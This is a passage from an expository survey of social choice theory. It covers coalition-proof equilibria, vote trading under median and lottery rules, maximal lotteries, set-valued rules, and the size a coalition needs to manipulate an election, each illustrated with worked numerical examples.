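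2. Some group would therefore gain by returning to the truth on one issue. Take the smallest such group. Peleg and Sudhölter show that its members lose on no issue by returning to the truth, so they gain by being honest about everything.
3. This group cannot be the whole electorate, because complete honesty produces the outcome that everyone wanted to escape.
4. With the other reports fixed, the members of the group face a generalized median rule with fewer voters, and honesty is coalition-proof there. Their return to the truth is self-enforcing, so the original agreement was not.

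A deal among only some of the voters reduces to the same case, because holding the other voters' honest reports fixed leaves a generalized median rule for the voters in the deal.

Breaking a deal sometimes takes more than one person. In an example from Peleg and Sudhölter, three voters decide on three projects by majority vote. Each voter values their own project at 4. Voters 1 and 2 each value the other's project at −1 and project 3 at −2. Voter 3 values project 1 at −1 and project 2 at −2.

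| How they vote | Approved projects | Voter 1 gets | Voter 2 gets | Voter 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three support every project | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voters 1 and 2 then turn against project 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

No single defector can change the outcome of the deal in the second row, because every project has three votes and needs only two. But voters 1 and 2 together can defeat project 3, and neither would gain by leaving the new arrangement. The deal is therefore not self-enforcing, and honesty is coalition-proof even though all three voters would prefer the second row.

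This conclusion depends on voters 1 and 2 being able to plot against voter 3. If the three voters don't speak again after making the deal, the deal holds. Peleg and Sudhölter define a *strong coalition-proof* equilibrium for such cases. It must withstand every joint deviation that no single member would want to leave, even if a pair would. Honest voting fails this test in the example.

Moreno, Berga and Barberà, in *Immunity to Credible Deviations from the Truth*, reach the same requirement by asking which agreements between manipulators are credible. This requirement is stricter than strategyproofness and looser than group strategyproofness. It is a better fit for a committee whose members make agreements in one open meeting and then vote in private.

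The assumption about ties matters for medians too. Suppose voter 1 in the town budget doesn't care about parks, voter 2 doesn't care about libraries, and both put 0 for the item they don't care about. If they both report (1, 1) instead, each gets what they want on the item they care about. Neither gains by going back to 0, so the trade is self-enforcing. If each cared even slightly about the other item, in theory the trade would collapse.

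### Pairs who would keep a deal

Serizawa turns the same idea into a requirement on rules. A rule is *effectively pairwise strategyproof* if no individual can gain by lying and no pair has a self-enforcing lie that helps one partner without hurting the other. A pair's lie is self-enforcing if neither partner could do better by changing their own report. The condition places no restriction on coalitions of three or more, so it looks mild.

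In economies with private goods, it turns out to exclude almost as much as full group-strategyproofness.

- When a group pays for a public good, each person's bill can depend only on how much of the good the group buys, and not otherwise on anybody's preferences. With standard continuous and convex preferences, any rule that meets the requirement is also strongly group-strategyproof.
- When people trade goods they already own, no efficient rule meets the requirement except dictatorship. This holds even if the domain includes only smooth preferences that depend on the proportions of the goods.
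- When people divide a fixed amount of one good and each has an ideal share, only the *uniform rule* meets the requirement, treats people with equal preferences equally, and gives everyone their ideal share whenever those shares add up. It gives people what they ask for up to a common cap if the good is scarce, and at least a common minimum if it is plentiful.

Ties explain why so little changes. Suppose Ann can switch between two reports in a way that changes Ben's bill for a public good but not her own bill or the amount of the good. When her honest report is the one that gives Ben the higher bill, she can make the other report as a favor. Ben gains and Ann loses nothing, so she has no reason to go back on the lie, and their agreement is self-enforcing. A rule that excludes such lies must therefore stop people from affecting one another's bills in this way.

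The result depends on counting Ann's favor as a successful deal although she doesn't gain from it. *On coalition-proof Nash equilibria in common agency games* (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, 1999) compares two requirements for a successful deal in games where several parties try to influence one agent. The first is that every deviator gains, and the second is only that at least one gains and none loses. The two requirements lead to different versions of coalition-proofness. For example, a losing bidder's favor to the winner of a second-price auction is a successful deal only under the second.

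### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize their strategies, but coalition-proof equilibria can fail to exist with as few as three players. Liu and colleagues adapt an example from the 1987 paper in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of all three. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the player at the top of that ranking gets three coins, the next gets two and the last gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

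Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have agreed on votes that give them 3, 2 and 0 coins, and that nobody can gain by changing their vote alone. Ben and Cleo can both switch to the ranking Ben, Cleo, Ann, which gives Ben 3 coins and Cleo 2. Ben now has the maximum, so he has no reason to break the new deal. Cleo could do better only by joining Ann in voting for a ranking with Cleo at the top. But Ann can't be voting for such a ranking, because Cleo could then have gained by changing her vote alone under the original agreement. The new deal is therefore self-enforcing, so the original agreement is not coalition-proof. By symmetry, neither is any other division, because the two players with the least can always do better together. Agreements that give nobody anything are even easier to rule out. Liu and colleagues prove that no agreement based on a shared lottery is coalition-proof in this game either.

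In other games, lotteries do restore stability. Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player version of matching pennies in which each player chooses heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3 if all three choices match, and otherwise each lose a penny to player 3. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, but the first two can then switch to tails together and win. If all three choose at random, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, and they can cut this loss to zero by both choosing heads. Without a shared lottery, no equilibrium is coalition-proof. But if players 1 and 2 secretly flip one coin to decide both their choices and player 3 flips another, everyone averages zero and no coalition can do better.

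Under a median rule, honesty is a coalition-proof equilibrium, so one always exists. Under rules that give people no dominant strategy, there may be no such equilibrium, and the concept then predicts nothing. Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) limits coalitions to a fixed size and requires each player's payoff to be concave in the combined strategies of any group. Under these conditions, finding an approximate coalition-proof equilibrium is as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in general.

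Liu and colleagues propose a substitute that always exists: the lottery over joint strategies that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets nothing. The best lottery picks one player at random to defect while the other cooperates, so each expects 0.5. A player who switched to always defecting would expect 0.6, as would each player if both always cooperated. No coalition can gain more than 0.1 per member, compared with 0.4 under mutual defection.

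Even an approximate version of this solution is NP-hard to compute in general. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially only with how densely the players' payoffs depend on one another, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption. Their measure also counts gains from deals that would later break down, and it assumes that coalition members can share their winnings. It therefore suits enforceable deals better than the unenforceable ones for which Bernheim and colleagues designed their concept.

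### Talk, outsiders and later meetings

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to competition between firms, entry deterrence and the design of social choice rules. All three applications assume that players can communicate freely but cannot make contracts, and that deviators deal only with one another.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. In the division game, Ann, who gets nothing from Ben and Cleo's deal, could offer Cleo first place in a new ranking and take second herself. Both would gain. The definition excludes this offer because it allows only members of a deviating group to deviate further. Ben and Cleo's deal therefore counts as self-enforcing, even though it would be no more secure than the one it replaced if outsiders could join in further deviations.

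The definition can also make deals look too fragile, since it assumes that people will break a promise for any gain. In the town budget example, voter 1 would betray voter 2 even to move the outcome a dollar closer to voter 1's best point. People who care about their reputation or about each other may keep the deal instead.

Reputation matters most when the same people vote again. Suppose the admission vote takes place every year, with the payoffs of the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, and the two voters agree that one betrayal ends their cooperation for good. A voter who breaks the deal gains 1 this year and loses 1 in each later year. The deal can therefore hold without a contract if both voters value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

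Future votes can also deter a faction. Ali and Liu (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, study which patterns of behavior survive joint deviations in games that repeat forever. One punishment for each player is enough, as long as every possible joint deviation includes someone who would not gain from it once their own punishment follows. That person will refuse to take part, which stops the deviation.

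### When enforcement is cheap

Voters don't need to trust each other if one person casts all their ballots. Suppose voters 1 and 2 in the town budget give their proxies to a party organizer, who reports (0.5, 0.5) for both. Neither voter can switch back to a truthful report at the last moment, so the trade holds. The theorem that the coordinate-wise median is coalition-proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each voter controls their own report.

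The threat of manipulation comes from an organizer who serves people with different preferences. A shareholder with 1,000 votes is like a coalition whose members all have the same preferences, and so has no reason to lie under an exactly strategyproof rule that chooses one outcome for everyone.

Ballots that others can check also make enforcement easier, but checking is not enough, because the outcome stands even if voter 1 learns after the count that voter 2 broke the deal. The partners also need a penalty, which can be smaller than what each gains from the trade. Each gains 0.29 from the even trade and could gain another 0.21 by betraying the other. If each leaves a friend a deposit worth slightly more than 0.21 to them, and gets it back only by showing a ballot marked (0.5, 0.5), neither has a reason to cheat.

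A designer who relies on coalition-proofness therefore needs secret ballots and separate voters. Without them, weak group-strategyproofness is the relevant standard again, and the coordinate-wise median fails it. If the partners can also pay one another, even that standard is too weak. In a legislature, however, citizens need the voting record to hold their representatives to account, and the parties to a vote trade can use the same record to check that everyone has kept their side of it.

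## Rules that return a lottery or a set of winners

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only deterministic rules that return a single outcome, so a designer might hope to do better by drawing lots or letting several options win. Both changes can protect against lies by individual voters, but how well they protect against lies by groups depends on how voters compare lotteries or sets.

### The random dictator

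A *random dictatorship* draws one ballot at random and adopts that voter's favorite option. No single voter can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and an honest ballot then gets the voter their favorite.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, described all the strategyproof lottery rules. If there are at least three options, voters can hold any ranking without ties, and every option is certain to win under some rankings, the only such rules are random dictatorships, in which voters may have unequal chances of being chosen as dictator. The last condition excludes rules such as drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. With three options, that rule gives a unanimous favorite only a two-thirds chance of winning.

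Suppose Ann likes a best, Ben likes b best, and c is a compromise. Each values their own favorite at 1, the compromise at 0.9 and the other's favorite at 0. The table gives Ann's expected value first and Ben's second.

| | Ben names b | Ben names c |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann names a** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.45 |
| **Ann names c** | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

If both voters name the compromise, each gets 0.9 instead of 0.5. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, because either could then get 0.95 by switching back to their favorite. The deal would hold if one organizer cast both ballots.

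### Gaining under some utility functions or under all

If Ann and Ben valued the compromise at 0.3, the same deal would cut each one's expected value from 0.5 to 0.3. Their rankings, which are all they report to the rule, would not change. A definition of group resistance for lotteries therefore has to specify which utility functions it considers.

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another for a voter if, for every option x, it gives the voter at least as high a chance of getting x or something they like at least as well. Equivalently, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Ann's deal with Ben lowers her chance of getting her favorite from 1/2 to 0 but raises her chance of getting her second choice or better from 1/2 to 1, so neither lottery dominates the other.

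A lenient standard counts a joint lie as successful only if every member of the coalition gains under every utility function that fits their ranking. Random dictatorship meets this standard when no voter is indifferent between alternatives, as Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2014) note in *On the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*. Some utility functions put almost all the value on a voter's favorite, so a successful lie cannot lower any member's chance of getting their favorite. When the coalition is honest, each of its ballots names some member's favorite. If a lie changes the vote totals, at least one of these favorites loses ballots and becomes less likely to win, so the members who like it best do not gain under every utility function.

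Under a demanding standard, a joint lie succeeds if each member gains under at least one utility function that fits their ranking, so Ann and Ben's deal succeeds. In 1979, Barberà proved that on the universal domain, ordinary dictatorships are the only lottery rules that prevent all such lies and let every option win for certain. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) extends the result with an argument that extends that deal to all voters. By Gibbard's theorem, the rule must be a random dictatorship. Suppose it draws one voter with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. That voter ranks c first, everyone else ranks b first, and all of them rank a second. If they vote honestly, every voter risks an outcome worse than a. Naming a together removes that risk, and each voter gains if they value a almost as highly as their favorite.

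Randomization therefore adds nothing under the demanding standard unless the designer restricts the domain, as Tang and colleagues did for lotteries over points in a plane. Brandt and colleagues restrict it to profiles with a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The rule that chooses this option resists all coalitions because it satisfies *preference reversal*, which means that the winner changes only if somebody switches from preferring the old winner to preferring the new one. Apart from dictatorships, no other rule on this domain resists all coalitions, with or without lotteries.

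This result assumes that the coalition's false ballots also produce a Condorcet winner. In practice, they may instead create a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option, so the rule needs a way to handle cycles. With an odd number of voters, adding even one profile without a Condorcet winner to the domain leaves only dictatorships.

### Lotteries when voters are indifferent

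If voters can be indifferent between options, groups can manipulate random dictatorship even under the lenient standard. The usual version for such voters is *random serial dictatorship*, which orders the voters at random and has each in turn narrow the remaining options to those they like best. Any options left at the end are equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose Ann approves of a and b, Ben of a and c, and Cleo of b and c, and each cares only about getting an approved option. With honest ballots, each option wins with probability 1/3, so each voter has a 2/3 chance of being satisfied. If Ann and Ben both claim to approve only of a, then a wins whenever either of them comes first in the order, and b and c have equal chances when Cleo comes first. The chances of a, b and c become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so Ann and Ben each have a 5/6 chance of being satisfied, while Cleo's chance falls to 1/3.

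Aziz and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and three options, no lottery rule can treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, prevent groups from gaining by misreporting their preferences, and always avoid choosing an option when another is better for some voter and worse for none. The proof uses only approval ballots from three voters.

1. If they approve of {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, symmetry gives each option a chance of 1/3.
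2. If they approve of {a}, {a} and {b, c}, the chance of a must again be 1/3. If it were higher, Ann and Ben would submit these ballots when their true preferences were those in step 1. If it were lower, they would do the reverse.
3. If they approve of {a}, {a, b} and {b}, option c never wins, and symmetry gives a and b a chance of 1/2 each. If Cleo approves of {b, c} instead, c still never wins, because b is just as good for Ann and Cleo and better for Ben. The chance of b must stay at 1/2, or Cleo would gain by submitting one of these ballots when the other was true.
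4. In step 2, Ben could therefore claim to approve of {a, b} and raise the chance of a from 1/3 to 1/2. This contradicts strategyproofness.

### Voters who care mainly about their favorite

Ann and Ben's deal works because they value the compromise highly. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies what rules can achieve if they have to deter manipulation only by voters with certain utility functions.

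One of Lederer's rules chooses an option if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise chooses the top option on a randomly drawn ballot. With ten voters and k = 2, suppose seven rank x first, two rank z first, and the last voter ranks y first, x second and z last. If the last voter is honest, x, y and z win with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. If that voter ranks x first instead, x wins for certain. When y is worth 1 to the voter and z is worth 0, the voter gains by lying if x is worth more than 1/3. In general, the rule is strategyproof for voters whose gap in value between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

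A second rule adopts any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise gives equal chances to all options that somebody ranks first. With three options, it is strategyproof for voters who value their second choice no more than the average of their first and last choices.

Lederer also shows that like-minded coalitions with these utility functions cannot gain. This result does not extend to coalitions whose members have different preferences. Suppose ten voters have ten different favorites, and all rank the same compromise second. Each values their favorite at 1, the compromise at 0.4 and everything else at almost 0. The first rule with k = 1 is strategyproof for these voters. Honest voting gives each of them about 0.1, but if all ten name the compromise, each gets 0.4.

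Even preventing manipulation by individual voters restricts what these rules can do. If voters can be nearly indifferent between their top two options, an efficient rule that prevents such manipulation can't give an option a chance of winning much higher than the share of voters who rank it first. With four or more options, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one can't be strategyproof, even if all voters attach the same known values to first place, second place and so on.

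### Maximal lotteries

*Maximal lotteries* choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and randomize when a majority cycle leaves none. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965 and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. Researchers have since applied them to training AI models.

The *majority margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. A lottery is maximal if an option drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over an option drawn from any other lottery. A maximal lottery is like the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors, except that some wins count for more than others.

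*On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) gives an example in which five voters rank three options as follows, best first.

- Voter 1: a, c, b
- Voter 2: a, b, c
- Voters 3 and 4: b, c, a
- Voter 5: c, a, b

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery gives each option a chance of 1/3. If voter 1 reports a, b, c instead, b beats c by four to one, and the chances of a, b and c become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. This lottery is maximal because each option's average margin against an option drawn from it is zero. For example, b loses to a by 1 with probability 3/5 and beats c by 3 with probability 1/5.

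The lie raises the chance of a from 1/3 to 3/5 and cuts the chance of b, voter 1's last choice, from 1/3 to 1/5. Voter 1 gains under every utility function that fits voter 1's true ranking. Maximal lotteries therefore fail the lenient standard even when only one voter lies.

Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018), in *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness*, prove resistance under a still more lenient test based on the *sure-thing principle*. A lie passes this test only if three things are true of the options that can win:

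- Any option that can win only after the lie is better for the voter than all those that could win before it.
- Any option that can win only before the lie is worse than all those that can win after it.
- Any option that can win in both cases has exactly the same chance in each.

Voter 1's lie fails the third condition, so it doesn't count as manipulation. The 2018 result concerns individuals and uses *strict* maximal lotteries, which give a chance to as many options as possible when several lotteries are maximal. Aziz, Brandt and Brill had already stated in 2013 that this kind of resistance extends to groups, and Brandt (2016) repeats this in the slides *On the Tradeoff Between Efficiency and Strategyproofness*.

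The table compares the two rules when nobody is indifferent between options. Any lie that counts as beneficial under one test also counts under every test below it, so manipulation is harder to prevent further down the table. *Bilinear dominance* requires that, for every pair of options, the chance that the new lottery yields the better option and the old lottery yields the worse one is at least as high as the chance of the reverse.

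| What each member's new lottery must pass | Example for a voter who ranks a, b, c | Random dictatorship resists groups | Strict maximal lotteries resist groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing test | From b 1/3, c 2/3 to a 2/3, b 1/3 | Yes | Yes |
| Bilinear dominance | From 1/3 each to a 1/2, b 1/2 | Yes | No |
| Better under every utility function | From b 1/2, c 1/2 to a 1/2, c 1/2 | Yes | No |
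| Better under some utility function | From a 1/2, c 1/2 to b for certain | No | No |

The protection in the first row is weak but has some practical value. If one alternative is certain to win, no coalition can change the result to a certain win for another alternative that all its members prefer. Aziz, Brandt and Brill point out that many familiar rules lack even this protection, including Borda's rule, which awards points by ballot position, and plurality voting with a runoff.

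### Sets of winners

A rule can also return all three options in a cycle and leave the final choice for later. To define manipulation, we need to know how voters compare sets. In 1977, Jerry Kelly proposed a cautious comparison, under which a voter prefers one set to another only if they like every option in the first at least as much as every option in the second, and some option in the first strictly more than some option in the second. Someone who ranks a, b, c prefers {a} to {a, b}, but cannot compare {b} with {a, b, c}. This comparison suits voters who know nothing about how the final choice will be made. A rule is *Kelly-strategyproof* if no voter can manipulate it to obtain a set they prefer in this sense.

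Felix Brandt proved in 2011 that several majority-based rules resist manipulation by groups under Kelly's comparison. One is the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Another is the *bipartisan set*, which contains the options that have a positive probability in the maximal lottery when all majority wins count equally. With an odd number of voters and no ties, both rules satisfy *set-monotonicity*, meaning that moving a losing option down on a ballot never changes the set of winners. This property is enough to prevent group manipulation under Kelly's comparison, as the following argument shows.

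1. Suppose a coalition lies and changes the winning set from Y to X, and every member prefers X to Y in Kelly's sense. The lie consists of reversals in which a member who truly ranks w above v reports v above w.
2. If w is not in Y, we can make that reversal in the honest profile without changing Y, because it only moves a losing option down. If v is not in X, we can undo the reversal in the false profile without changing X, for the same reason.
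3. Any other reversal would have w in Y and v in X. But every member likes each option in X at least as well as each option in Y, so nobody who joins the coalition truly ranks w above v.
4. We can therefore remove every difference between the two profiles while the winning sets stay at Y and X. The same ballots would then produce two different sets, which is impossible.

Some of these steps may produce ballots that are not consistent rankings, but the argument still holds because the rules use only pairwise majorities. Aziz, Brandt and Brill adapted part of Brandt's argument to maximal lotteries.

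### Who breaks the tie?

The main objection is that a town can build only one clubhouse, so somebody has to choose from the winning set. Voters who know how that choice will be made can vote with it in mind. In the five-voter example, the top cycle is {a, b, c}. Suppose the town breaks ties alphabetically, so a wins. Voter 3, whose true ranking is b, c, a, can report c, b, a instead. Then c beats both other options and wins outright, which voter 3 prefers to a win for a. Under Kelly's comparison, this lie doesn't count as a gain, because voter 3 prefers b, one of the original winners, to c.

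The same problem arises with any fixed tie-break, alphabetical or not. The tie-break turns the set rule into a rule with one winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If the town draws lots instead, Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies.

Defenders can reply that voters often don't know how a tie will be resolved, but this helps only if voters know very little. If they expect a chair to choose according to a fixed ranking that they don't know, and there are enough options, individuals can manipulate every efficient rule that depends only on which option wins each pairwise majority vote. Brandt and Geist showed this with a computer search in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*.

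There is a better reply when the set itself is the final decision, such as a shortlist or a region. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) studies single-dipped preferences over sites on a line, where everyone's favorite site is at one end. In this setting, a strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and chooses only sites that somebody likes best has two thresholds. It chooses only the left end if few people favor the right, only the right end if many do, and both ends in between.

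Like majority voting between two options when nobody is indifferent, these rules are strongly group-strategyproof because everyone who would gain from a change already votes for it. Even a coin toss between the two ends would not bring back the incentive to lie here, because each voter would still prefer their own end to the toss and the toss to the other end.

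## How large a coalition has to be

Few of the rules above withstand every coalition, but a weakness matters less if exploiting it takes thousands of people instead of two. The number needed depends mainly on how evenly the other voters are divided and how much the coalition knows about their votes.

### Small gains for individuals

Suppose each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. A rule is *epsilon-strategyproof* if nobody can gain more than a small amount ε in expected utility by lying, whatever the others report. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) explains that ε on this scale is a share of the largest gain anyone could get under any rule, not a sum of money.

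If k people with identical utilities switch from the truth to a lie one at a time, as in the argument for exactly strategyproof rules, each switch raises their shared utility by at most ε, so they gain at most kε in total. With ε at 0.001, 200 people can gain up to 0.2, a fifth of the distance between their worst outcome and their best. For 1,000 people the limit is 1, which is the full distance, so it rules out no possible gain.

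When the outcome is the mean of the reports, a coalition can come close to this limit. Suppose 1,000 people report points on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person's loss is the distance between the outcome and their best point. One report moves the mean by at most 0.001, so nobody acting alone can gain more than that. If 800 people want 0 and 200 want 0.2, honest reports give a mean of 0.04. If the 200 all report 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.2 and each gains 0.16.

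The limit does not cover people who trade votes, because ε restricts only how much a voter can gain from their own lie. In the vote on admitting two candidates, suppose each voter values the four outcomes, from best to worst, at 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The rule is exactly strategyproof, so ε and kε are both 0. But if the two voters agree to name nobody, the value of the outcome to each rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Each loses 0.1 by dropping their own candidate and gains 0.9 when the other voter does the same.

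To guard against vote trading, a designer has to limit how much one report can change the outcome for anybody. The mean does this. Any 200 of the 1,000 people can move it by at most 0.2, so none of them can gain more than 0.2, however much their aims differ.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth 2013) uses research on protecting personal data to describe a similar limit for lotteries over any set of options. A lottery rule is *ε-differentially private* if a change in one person's report multiplies anyone's expected utility by at most e^ε. Changing k reports then multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Pai and Roth conclude that a coalition of k can gain no more than about 2kε, and they contrast this with strategyproof rules, which in general give no guarantee against collusion. For a coalition of 200 and an ε of 0.001, the definition implies a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18.

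One rule of this kind gives each option a chance of winning proportional to e^(εv/2), where v is its number of votes. In small electorates, this protection often lets a less popular option win. With 10,000 voters and an ε of 0.001, an option that leads another by 5,500 votes to 4,500 wins only 62% of the time. With a million voters and the same percentages, it is practically certain to win. Pai and Roth also mention a drawback that remains in large electorates. If no report makes much difference, any report, honest or not, is nearly the best a voter can do.

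### The square root of the electorate

Ordinary voting rules don't limit influence in this way, since a single ballot can decide a tied election. But ties are rare in large electorates. Theorists work out how many people a coalition typically needs by assuming that voters choose at random and calculating how close the result is likely to be.

Suppose n voters each toss a fair coin to choose between x and y under plurality rule. A coalition of other voters likes z best, y second and x least. Voting honestly for z would not change the result, so its members consider voting for y. The standard deviation of x's lead over y is √n, which is 100 votes with 10,000 voters and 1,000 votes with a million. If x is ahead, the coalition can make y win only if its members outnumber x's lead.

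| Members of the coalition | Chance of overturning a win for x, 10,000 other voters | Chance of overturning a win for x, 1,000,000 other voters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 68% | 8% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 24% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 68% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

An electorate 100 times as large requires a coalition only 10 times as large for the same chance of success. Manipulating a larger electorate therefore takes a smaller share of its voters, such as 0.1% of a million compared with 1% of 10,000.

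The same threshold applies to almost every common voting rule. In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) consider rules under which each ballot adds to a list of running totals and the winner depends only on the order of those totals. If the coalition has about n^p members, with p below 1/2, the chance that it can manipulate is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). Slinko, in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, finds the same order for rules that award points by ballot position. When p is 1/4, the bound is of order 1/10 for a coalition of 10 among 10,000 voters, and 1/32 for a coalition of 32 among a million.

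In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013) describe what happens near the threshold. They take a coalition of c√n people and let n grow. As c rises from zero, the chance that the coalition can change the result climbs smoothly towards 1. When c is large, the coalition can almost always elect any candidate. The proofs assume that voters choose independently from the same distribution, that every ranking has some chance of appearing, and that every candidate has a real chance of winning.

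Mossel and colleagues measure power, so they count any coalition that can change the result, even if its members wouldn't want to. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, counts only lies that benefit everyone who tells them and finds the same threshold for many common rules. The chance that some group of up to B voters can gain is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n. Electing the candidate who would have come last is harder, because all m candidates must be nearly tied. Under most rules that award points by position, the chance of this is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1).

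Simulations match the theory at realistic electorate sizes. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) simulated elections in which each voter vetoes one of three candidates and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. The chance that m extra voters could elect a chosen candidate fitted the curve 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n) at every electorate size n. The chance is one third with no extra voters, since the candidate may win without help, and rises to 75% when m is √n and 97% when m is 3√n. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) tested single transferable voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices. A coalition of about √n people who all cast the same ballot succeeded about half the time.

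Another reason this second rule once looked safe is that finding a successful lie under it is NP-hard, so in the worst case a computer may need an impractically long time. But Walsh's program quickly found a lie for a single voter, or proved that none existed, in almost every one of millions of simulated elections. Computational difficulty therefore does little to increase the number of voters needed to manipulate the rule.

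The square-root threshold doesn't apply to the median rule when preferences are single-peaked, because no coalition of any size can then gain by lying.

### Electorates that lean one way

A fair coin is a poor model of most elections. Suppose each voter in the plurality example chooses x with a probability of 52%. The expected lead for x is then 4% of the votes, or 400 votes with 10,000 voters and 40,000 with a million. Chance still moves the lead by only about 100 votes in the smaller electorate and 1,000 in the larger, so in both a coalition has to be roughly 4% of the size of the rest of the electorate. The expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the effect of chance grows only in proportion to √n, so in a large enough electorate even a slight lean matters more than chance.

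By Xia's general theorem, the threshold is of order √n, where n is the number of voters, if the assumptions about voters allow the expected vote to be a tie. If they rule out an expected tie but a large coalition could still change the result, the threshold is a fixed fraction of n, and the probability that a coalition well below it can change the result shrinks exponentially as n grows.

When voters lean strongly enough toward one ranking, even a coalition of everyone who would gain from misreporting is too small to change the winner. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, models an election with m candidates in which each voter holds one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks the candidates at random. Under plurality, the candidate at the top of that ranking leads with an expected vote share of θ + (1 − θ)/m, while an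 expected share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to the leader. These voters can elect the rival only if they outnumber the leader's voters, which requires θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With four candidates, this critical value is 20%. If θ is 10%, the leader gets 32.5% and each rival 22.5%. A rival needs extra votes from just over 10% of the electorate, and 22.5% would be willing to switch to that rival. If θ is 30%, the leader gets 47.5%, but only 35% of voters prefer a given rival to the leader, so no coalition can succeed.

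In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) calculates the critical lean for all the standard rules that use rankings. A large electorate is almost certain to contain a coalition that can gain if its lean is below this value, and almost certain not to if its lean is above it. The table gives some of the values for five candidates. *Maximin* elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best, and *instant-runoff voting* is the elimination rule that Walsh tested.

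| Rule | Critical lean with five candidates |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 9% |
| Maximin | 14% |
| Plurality | 23% |
| Borda | 50% |
| Veto | 100% |

Instant-runoff voting does so well because even a slight lean gives the leading candidate x more than an average share of first places among every set of candidates that includes x. Voters who lie to elect d prefer d to x, so their honest ballots give x no first places while d is still in the race, and lying cannot lower x's count. Since x stays above average, the rule never eliminates x before d, and x beats d if the two meet in the last round.

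Real preferences don't follow this simple model, but it predicts fairly well which rules are most vulnerable. Durand tested it on 11,215 preference profiles based on film ratings from Netflix and 10,044 based on political elections. In both sets, the order of the rules was close to the prediction. The main exceptions were among rules that the model handles badly, such as Bucklin's and Coombs's. On the Netflix data, a coalition could manipulate instant-runoff voting in less than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of candidates.

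All these calculations assume that voters are independent apart from their common lean. Xia shows that this assumption matters. If an adversary can alter a fixed share of the ballots, however small, before the coalition acts, the worst-case chance that a single voter can manipulate no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. A rumor that sways 1% of voters could have a similar effect if it brought the leading candidates level.

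### Obvious group manipulation

The square-root results count a lie as available if it would succeed given how everyone else has voted. The coalition may have no way of knowing this. Arribillaga and colleagues study coalitions at the opposite extreme, whose members know one another's preferences and can commit to a joint report but know nothing about how outsiders will vote. They can work out only which outcomes each joint report leaves open. A joint lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of the following is true:

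- Honesty leaves open some outcome that every member likes less than everything the lie leaves open.
- The lie leaves open some outcome that every member likes more than everything honesty leaves open.

Suppose five people choose among w, x, y and z by plurality. Three of them like w, x and y best, respectively, and all three like z least. If they vote honestly, the other two can elect z. If all three vote for x, x is certain to win, and they all prefer x to z. The three can work this out without knowing anything about the other two voters.

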